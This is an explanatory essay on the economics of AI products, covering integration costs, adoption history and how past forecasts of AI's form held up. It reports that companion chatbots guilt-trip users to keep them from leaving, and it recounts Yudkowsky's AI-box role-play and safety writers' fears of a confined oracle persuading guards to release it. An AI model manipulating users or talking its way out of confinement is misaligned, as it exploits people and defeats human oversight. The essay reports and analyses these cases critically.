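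Some of these apps also try to delay the user's departure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot tried to keep the user there by, for example, making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so designers can choose to leave them out.

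### Subscriptions and training for time spent

Companion apps earn much of their money from subscriptions, which suggests that charging users directly does not remove the incentive to hold on to them. But it does change that incentive, because extra hours of use add to the supplier's costs without directly adding revenue, so the supplier gains by keeping people subscribed for longer. If a $20 monthly subscription loses 10% of its customers each month, the average customer stays for ten months and pays $200. If a daily habit cuts the loss to 8%, the average customer stays for 12.5 months and pays $250.

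The most profitable subscriber is therefore someone who uses the product briefly every day and never cancels. Tactics that prolong a single conversation may lose money, since De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A product can create the same daily habit by being useful, so frequent visits alone do not show that a supplier is exploiting anyone.

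The public evidence that developers train models directly to increase the time people spend using them is weak. OpenAI denies doing so, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company's stated aim that people should use ChatGPT when it is helpful and "not use it when it isn't". The most direct claim to the contrary is the secondhand remark Kokotajlo passed on about product teams training ChatGPT to retain users. Outsiders cannot check either claim without seeing the reward signals.

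The evidence that companies select for return visits is stronger. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the results it compares in A/B tests. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that testers had been more likely to come back daily to the version that proved sycophantic. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had since set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. If a company trains ten versions of a model without rewarding usage and then releases the one that testers return to most, it has still selected for return visits.

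This kind of selection favors frequent visits over long ones. OpenAI publicizes its number of weekly users, and a person needs only one short visit to be counted. A product team trying to raise that number has good reason to bring people back every week, but much less reason to keep them for another hour.

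## How the cost of fitting a technology in decides where it is used

A person can start using a chatbot within a minute, for free, and stop just as easily. An employer that wants the same model to process insurance claims has to connect it to the company's records, retrain staff, decide who checks the results and perhaps satisfy a regulator. *Integration cost* is what a user must spend on such changes, beyond the purchase price. It is often much larger than the price, and it varies so much between kinds of work that a technology can spread quickly in one and hardly at all in another, even if it works equally well in both.

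### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why heavy spending on computers had raised measured productivity so little. Electricity supplied 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80% in 1930, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025), but most of the benefit to factories came late in that period.

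A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first manufacturers to install large electric motors mostly used them to turn the shafts they already had. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. This made sense because the owners had already paid for the shafts, the workers knew how to maintain them, and the mill only had to replace its steam engines to get cheap power from a dam upriver.

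Cheaper power was worth little because fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. In the 1890s some factories adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, which would have lowered production costs by 0.75% at most.

Much larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes above them. Many reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Suppose materials were half of a factory's costs (an invented share) and output rose by 25% while its other costs stayed the same. The cost of each item would fall by 10%, more than 13 times the best saving from coal. These reports may well be too high, because they came from people who had chosen electricity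 and were speaking at engineering meetings.

To get these gains, a manufacturer had to buy motors with five to seven times the total capacity that group drive needed, rearrange the machines and, ideally, put up a new single-story building. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to scrap factories that still worked. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914, and in the 1920s firms had the money to build new plants. Productivity (output relative to labor and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit, because immigration had fallen sharply and higher wages were pushing employers to use labor better.

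The final form was easier to foresee than the date. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to eventually drive nearly all large tools, but some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran on long shafts until 1962. A forecaster could also have guessed that printers and clothing makers would adopt motors early, because they needed clean air and steady speeds, and motors could provide both without any rebuilding.

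### The work that buyers have to do

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call the work buyers do to fit a technology in *co-invention*. Users make a technology valuable through their own experiments and discoveries, such as a new factory layout or a new way for a bank to handle accounts.

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied the move from mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and reservations, to networks of smaller machines. In the late 1980s technologists expected large organizations to switch fairly quickly, because the new systems were easier to use and seemed likely to cost less. One popular theory was that organizations with the most complicated systems would switch first because they were the least happy with what they had. They tested this and other theories by following 12,545 American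 computing centers from 1989 to 1994. They found that complex systems and programs written for a single organization made switching more expensive and slowed it. The evidence did not support two common explanations for the delay, that manufacturers had locked their customers in and that computer departments were protecting their jobs.

Hardware made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical center's budget, so even free computers would have cut the bill by a quarter at most. A forecaster who looked only at the falling price of computers would have expected a much quicker change. Personal computers did spread quickly through the same companies in the 1980s. An employee could use a spreadsheet without changing anyone else's job, whereas a new payroll system affected everyone. *Information technology use and economic growth* (Bresnahan, 2025) still gives the lag of co-invention behind invention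 as the main explanation for slow growth in the computer age.

### A cost test for automation

Studies of AI and jobs have often counted the tasks that AI could do, without asking whether an employer would save money by using it. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added that question for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in American jobs that such software could do, asked people who knew the work how accurate it had to be, and estimated the cost of a system that accurate. In simplified form, an employer should automate a task if:

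build cost ÷ years of use + yearly running cost < yearly wages saved

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their working time checking ingredients. A camera system that did all the checking would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year. They put the engineering cost of a custom system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over a five-year life, ignoring interest, that comes to about $596,000 a year, or 41 times the saving. The system would break even at a company with about 207 bakers, excluding the cost of data and computing.

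Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in American businesses outside farming, and only 23% of that pay went to tasks that passed the test. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. When one supplier could serve a whole industry and spread the cost over many customers, it rose to as much as 88%, according to *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the same team.

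The engineering costs came from a single earlier project, though no change to any one cost assumption raised the share above 33%. A more serious limitation is that the test holds the way people work fixed. Svanberg and colleagues say they did not try to model the kind of reorganization that followed electricity. A similar test in 1895 would have compared the price of a motor with the price of the coal it saved, and missed most of electricity's eventual value.

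The cost of building a system has since fallen sharply for many tasks. A bakery no longer has to train its own model, because it can send photographs to a general-purpose model and pay for each one. Suppose it sends 60,000 photographs a year at one cent each and spends $3,000 a year on the camera and upkeep (all invented figures). The system then costs $3,600 a year, well below the $14,400 it would save by replacing all the checking. But the bakers still have to unpack the flour, hold it up to the camera and throw out whatever has spoiled. If the system saves only a quarter of the checking time, it saves $3,600, which just covers its cost. Even all the checking takes only three-tenths of one baker's time, so the bakery can't cut a job and benefits only if the bakers have other useful work to do.

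As models get cheaper, the decision to automate therefore depends less on the cost of the system and more on how much work it removes. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models employers who can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Good accuracy is often cheap, but the last few errors are very expensive to remove, so the cheapest choice is frequently to let software do some of the work and pay a person to finish it. The paper estimates that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm has its own system, mostly through partial automation. The earlier 23% came from a different economic model, so the lower figure does not mean that automation has become less attractive. The share worth automating again rises sharply when many firms use one system.

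### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. Hospitals use the radiology devices to move urgent scans up the queue, measure tumors, sharpen images and mark possible problems for a radiologist to check.

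Hospitals also hired more radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and expected about 47,000 by 2055, even if the number of training places stayed the same.

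Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He had meant only reading images, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right, but following his advice to stop training radiologists would have made it even harder for hospitals to fill vacancies. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, five annual groups of roughly 1,100 would be missing by now, or about a seventh of the profession.

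Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors. In one study of three hospitals, they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images, so software that halved this would free only about 18% of their working hours. Most approved tools also check for only one or a few conditions on one type of scan, so a hospital that wants to cover everything a radiologist looks for has to buy, connect and test many of them.

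Liability works like any other running cost. Suppose software working alone missed one more serious disease per 10,000 scans than a radiologist would, and each miss cost $500,000 in compensation (again, invented figures). The expected cost would be $50 a scan. Medicare pays a radiologist only about $10 to read a chest X-ray, so the hospital would lose money even if the software were free. If a radiologist checks and signs every report, the risk stays roughly the same, but the hospital still has to pay much of the wage bill.

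A supplier can take on the risk itself if the task is narrow enough. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's accuracy and carries malpractice insurance. The system looks for one disease, and clinics use it where no eye specialist is available, so it adds a service without having to fit into a specialist's routine.

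Existing rules also affect how much a hospital can save. Sweden has two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software decided which images needed a second reader. This cut the number of readings by 44%, while the clinics found more cancers. American clinics generally use one reader, so they have no second reading to drop.

Hinton was largely right that software would read many images well. His advice to stop training radiologists failed because he assumed that hospitals would replace radiologists with the software, when it was cheaper and safer to give it to radiologists as a tool.

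### Driverless cars

Many forecasters in the 2010s pictured the driverless car as something a household would buy. In 2016 Elon Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves within about a year, and that owners would send them out to earn money as taxis.

Other companies expected self-driving cars to be used first in ride-hailing fleets. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for such fleets by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, said that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Both forecasts were much too early, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, but fleets did come first.

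Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber handled far more, about 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide in late 2025, but no carmaker offered private buyers anything comparable to Waymo's cars. Tesla's owners still had to supervise their cars. Mercedes had sold a system that let the driver look away on certain highways at limited speeds, but left it out of its updated S-Class in early 2026.

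The cost test helps explain why fleets came first. A driverless taxi saves a driver's wage, whereas a household with a driverless car saves its own time, which nobody was paying for. A taxi also spreads the cost of equipment over many more miles. If the sensors and computers add $50,000 to the price and last five years (invented figures), they cost about 83 cents a mile for a family that drives 12,000 miles a year and about 17 cents a mile for a taxi that covers 60,000.

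Waymo makes a detailed map of each area and tests its cars there before it carries passengers. A taxi company can refuse trips outside the mapped area, but people who buy a car expect to be able to drive it to another state.

Licensing adds a cost that a company must pay before its first ride. In California, a company needs permits from the motor vehicle department to test and then operate driverless cars, separate approval from the utilities commission to charge passengers, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. A company with thousands of cars can spread this cost over millions of rides.

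One accident can also end a business. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another driver had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. A carmaker that sold driverless cars to the public would be exposed to claims over each car for as long as it was on the road, even if the owner never cleaned the sensors.

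Even Tesla began with a fleet, launching its own taxi service in June 2025 in a limited part of Austin with an employee in each car. Private ownership of self-driving cars may still follow, since the equipment is getting cheaper and Waymo has discussed personal cars with Toyota. The early forecasts would then have been wrong more about the order and date than about the final form.

### The argument over how fast AI can spread

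In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize from this kind of history. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt the products. Methods can improve very quickly. Products take longer, because even a recommender system that relies on machine learning may need around a million lines of ordinary code. Adoption takes longest, because people have to change their habits and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

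*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes the figures they used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate is based on people getting 25% more done in an hour with AI.

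In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and others (2025) agree on some points with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups expect rare errors to keep AI out of settings that demand very high reliability until at least 2029, even as its economic effect becomes comparable to the internet's. This seems too broad if it applies to specialized systems, because a company can sometimes make a system reliable enough by restricting where it operates, as with robotaxis.

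Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that changes in people and organizations will determine how fast the effects come. They therefore concede a good deal about capability but keep the claim about integration, which is the part of the position that the history of factories supports best.

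One objection is that chatbots have spread faster than earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more and that many people who had tried chatbots hardly used them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons, and that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own software.

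The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the share of American working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would reach a quarter of working hours around the end of 2028. Electricity took about two decades to go from about 5% of factory power to half.

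Hours of use are a poor measure of how much work has been reorganized. An employee who asks a chatbot to improve a report is doing the same job with a better tool, much as the Taftville mill ran the same looms with a new motor. Chatbots spread quickly partly because the people around the user have to change so little, so their rapid spread is weak evidence of how soon a hospital will change who reads its scans.

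The other objection is that AI agents can do the integration work themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code and that some companies now write very little by hand. If agents can cheaply rewrite old programs, they remove one of the main obstacles that Bresnahan and Greenstein found. How much this helps depends on how much of the integration cost is software:

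remaining cost = software share ÷ improvement + everything else

If software makes up 60% of a project's integration cost and agents cut the software's cost to a tenth, the total falls to 46% of what it was (0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.4 = 0.46). Even if the software were free, the 40% spent on training, checking, negotiation and legal approval would remain. Agents can help with some of that work too, by writing training materials or preparing an application to a regulator. They can't overcome another organization's refusal to cooperate, such as Amazon's ban on shopping agents.

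OpenAI's success in selling coding tools to businesses is consistent with this. Programmers can test whether an agent's code works and undo a change that fails, so they need less of the checking that makes AI expensive in a hospital. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Both sides therefore have good evidence, but it comes from different kinds of work.

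Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where new companies can replace old ones. Many of the gains from electricity came when firms built new factories, and a new company can likewise organize its work around AI agents from the start. In software, a few people can start such a company in a week. A new hospital or taxi fleet still needs buildings or vehicles, insurance and a license, so we expect established ways of working to last much longer in those industries.

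## What people expected AI products to be

By late 2026 more than a billion people were using chatbots, mostly for free, and businesses were paying for agents that write software. In hindsight, we can explain much of this by who pays and how much users have to change. Most people who wrote about AI before these products existed predicted some aspects of their form correctly and missed others.

### Oracles and genies

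In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several possible types of AI system far more capable than people. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has a broad, lasting goal and pursues it without waiting for instructions. Bostrom wanted to know which type would be safest and was not predicting what companies would sell, but his types fit later products rather well. ChatGPT in 2022 was close to an oracle. A coding agent that takes a task, edits the files and stops is close to a genie.

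Bostrom also argued that an oracle could be used as a genie, because its owner could ask how to get something done and then follow the answer. Programmers soon did this with language models. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, repeatedly prompted a model for the next step and then carried it out.

Many writers on AI safety expected the owners of an advanced AI system to confine it. They usually pictured an oracle that ran on a computer with no internet connection and answered questions typed by a few screened people. Their main worry was that it would persuade someone to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played the AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the person playing its guard to let it out.

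OpenAI did nearly the opposite. It let the public open ChatGPT accounts, and in March 2023 it began connecting the chatbot to the web and to other companies' services. The model was far weaker than Bostrom's oracle, so its release is weak evidence of how a company would treat a superintelligence. But the idea of a boxed oracle overlooked the years before superintelligence, when AI systems would be useful enough to sell and too weak to seem worth confining. It also overlooked the need to recover training costs. If a model costs $100 million to train, recovering that sum takes five million monthly payments of $20, which a handful of screened users are unlikely to provide.

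### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people worried about AI had overlooked a safer kind of product, which he called a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

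The independent writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would be worth more to their owners because nobody would have to read and approve each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the software takes one minute on each. An agent finishes in 50 minutes, but if a person takes ten minutes to notice and approve each result, the task takes more than nine hours. Gwern also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because a system that can act can choose which information to gather and learn from the results.

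For about two years after ChatGPT's release, most people used language models as the kind of tool Karnofsky had described, reading an answer and deciding what to do with it. Agents came next, as Gwern had predicted, and coding agents are now a large business. But where mistakes have serious consequences, AI products still work partly as tools and leave the final decision to a person. OpenAI's wallet asks the user to approve each purchase, and a radiologist still signs the report. Gwern's argument is strongest for work that someone can easily check or undo, and he gave too little weight to other work.

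In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a third possibility. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each for a limited task such as translating a text or checking a design. Together, the services could do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new services, without any single system having broad goals of its own.

Companies do buy AI largely in this way, through APIs, and developers use AI to help build the next AI. Drexler's main error was to expect breadth to come from the collection of services as a whole. One language model can translate, write advertisements and repair code, and many products are different ways of using the same model. Building a separate system for each task would have meant paying an engineering cost like the bakery's $1,765,000 each time, whereas a general model spreads the cost of its training over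 every use.

None of these writers said much about who would pay. They were debating safety, and perhaps the payer seemed a detail. But Lanier foresaw a problem in the 1990s, when he asked which businesses would want to influence an agent. An oracle that answers every question truthfully can still have advertisements under its answers, and this problem cannot be found by classifying systems by their degree of freedom.

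### A law for systems with one purpose

Legislators have to assume what form a product will take, because a law must say whom it applies to. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Act that sorted systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the supplier designed and marketed them for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed eight high-risk areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control, where suppliers would have to test and document their systems. Chatbot suppliers would mainly have to ensure that people were told they were talking to a machine. Suppliers of most other software would have no new duties.

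This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its supplier knows what it is for, but badly for a language model. If an employer pastes 200 applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, the employer is using the model for high-risk work that its developer never specified. The developer could say it had not intended this use, and the employer could not test or document a model it had not trained.

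The Commission could have foreseen the problem, because GPT-3 had been available through an API for ten months. EU governments began adding provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and the European Parliament added its own in 2023. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

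The Commission was largely right about which tasks people would use AI for. The high-risk list stayed in the law, and employers do use AI to screen applicants. But the Commission was wrong about the form the product would take. To correct this, lawmakers added a rule based on a rough measure of capability to a law based on use.

### What Kokotajlo expected in 2021

Kokotajlo's scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is easier to score because it gives a year for everything. In 2025 a reader picked out 35 statements from the entries for 2022 to 2024 that could count as meaningful predictions. The reader gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong, and also rated how hard it had been to predict, from 1 to 5. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search in doubtful cases.

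| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The grader's totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong predictions do not match the yearly figures. The published average was 1.43 points out of 2, but the yearly figures give 1.34 (47 points for 35 predictions). Kokotajlo did well by either average. Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 when other researchers scored them on the same scale, but they looked 36 years ahead on average. The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully right also fell with distance, from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

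It is hard to tell from these scores how well he forecast the form AI products would take. The 35 items include "the hype is building", which describes neither a capability nor a product. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, but did not score the two groups separately. The predictions that impressed the grader most were about revenue, model size and computing power. The grader marked as wrong a prediction that chatbots would have reached most of their likely users by 2024. Another reader thought the prediction was exactly right, but ChatGPT has since grown from 700 million to 1.2 billion weekly users in a year.

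Kokotajlo forecast the form of AI products well, judging by his own review in his 2026 interview with Collier. He predicted almost to the year when programs that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents. He correctly described the main product of 2026 as an assistant that browses the web, works for long periods by itself and chats with its user. He also expected it to play video games, but that ability cost too much for what it would earn. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by then was too low.

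He was less accurate about how developers would train AI systems. He expected them to use games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, but they built practice environments out of mathematics, programming and web research instead. This probably affected the product too, since agents trained on programming problems are good at work that businesses will pay for.

Kokotajlo also predicted how chatbots' personalities would develop. He expected companies to first make chatbots deny having feelings, and thought competition would then lead to more interesting answers. The denials did come first, and companies have since tried different approaches. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude's character, while OpenAI, in Kokotajlo's description, presents ChatGPT more as a tool. Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had acted out of conviction rather than in response to customers,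 and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overestimated the market's influence.

His largest error was about mass AI propaganda, which he now thinks fell well short of what he feared, though he is unsure. He had also expected American liberals and conservatives to move to entirely separate sets of online services by 2026. He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating political speech in ways that conservatives disliked, but several of them stopped. The form these services took depended on company politics, which no forecast of AI capabilities would have captured.

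### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 for the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. If a test score was predicted to rise by 40 points and rose by 26, the pace would be 65%.

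Their main estimate was that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They had dropped some older predictions by then, so the rise does not prove that progress sped up. They were also grading their own work, although they published the individual results.

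Measuring the pace of progress can show how wrong a forecast was about speed, but to check its predictions about form we have to look at what the scenario describes. In it, companies advertise a "personal assistant" in mid-2025 that can order a burrito and asks the user to confirm the purchase, but few people use it. OpenAI released a similar agent in July 2025 and demonstrated it booking a trip, and it too struggled to find users. Coding agents do much better at the same time in the scenario, which also happened. The scenario's authors expected people to give these agents instructions through workplace chat programs, but they say this was not especially common.

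The scenario therefore got the product, the main users and the most valuable task right. This is less impressive than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, because that part of the scenario covered only the next few months and coding assistants were already selling well. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also held up. According to a reply at Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario.

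AI 2027 was less accurate about who would control the technology. In the scenario, one American company leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors put the real lead at the end of 2025 at two months or less. When several suppliers are nearly level, customers can switch between them more easily, which limits what any of them can charge. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors had seen no sign of this by August. Their largest numerical error was about how much AI would matter to the public, though they suspect the survey they chose was a poor measure of this.

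In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued from trends in computing power and efficiency that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. An analyst who checked the trends a year later found that investment, chip production and electricity use were close to his figures, while revenue was several months behind.

In March 2026, a second review, done mostly by Claude, compared revenue with Aschenbrenner's curve, and revenue still looked like his clearest miss. He had sketched revenue doubling every six months and reaching a rate of $100 billion a year at a single company by mid-2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which includes sales that cloud companies make for it, comes to about $68 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's curve passes that level around March 2026, so on this measure he was about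 five months early, a small error in the predicted rate of growth.

A scorecard from June 2026 covers eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Its compiler judged three to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track concern capability, computing power and investment. The wrong one concerns control. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret, but the compiler found Chinese open-weight models only three to six months behind the best closed ones. Some readers objected that the best models are still closed, as he had said. The compiler graded the broader claim, that open models would fade, because Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy depends on it. That seems fair, since secrecy is worth much less if it protects a lead for six months rather than ten years.

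The scorecard lists as open the prediction that the US government will start its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It has no separate item for the product Aschenbrenner described in most detail, a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee, message its colleagues and use their software. Coding agents do part of this. Aschenbrenner thought such a worker would need so little adaptation that companies might adopt it very suddenly, which would seriously challenge the view that integration takes decades. The compiler admits that concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to grade, so scorecards are more useful for judging forecasts of capability than forecasts of form.

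### Models for a few users

Confined AI systems with few users have partly come back, although predicting them looked like a mistake in 2023. In a *restricted release*, a developer offers a model only to chosen partners. In *internal deployment*, a developer uses its model inside the company and may also sell it.

Several people expected this. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. In AI 2027, the leading company uses its best model to speed up its own research and decides not to release a stronger successor. Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to guard their models as state secrets. Bostrom's oracle also had few users, but he had in mind a single project rather than a company with a billion customers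 for its weaker models.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but Mythos 5 only to partners in Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in software, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Such limits exist because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. OpenAI did something similar in September, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

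A company may restrict a model because it is expensive to run as well as because it is dangerous. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* includes one commentator's view that cost was also holding back an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic described as "very expensive" to serve. Even if the model were harmless, a company might start with a few large customers, since businesses will pay for expensive uses that a consumer's subscription would not cover. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether cost or danger mattered more.

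A government can also decide who gets access. On June 12, 2026, days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms the order, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check nationality.

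Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It also argued that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

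The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to DW, a few American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 a week earlier, and the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

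Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for expecting the government to take a much larger role in AI for national security reasons. But he imagined a government project, whereas this was a letter to a private company about a product already on sale. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives asked for fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* expressed as much unease about leaving the choice to a company, and called deciding who gets the best models "a new form of power".

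Internal deployment is harder to observe. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, "Model 2", that was somewhat better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to release. Staff were using both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so the disclosure is weak evidence that the company was holding back a product because of danger. But it is good evidence that a model can be deployed without being for sale. The developer's own staff use the model, largely to build more AI, and the money comes from investors and from customers of other models. A forecaster who judges when a capability arrived by the products on sale will therefore date it too late.

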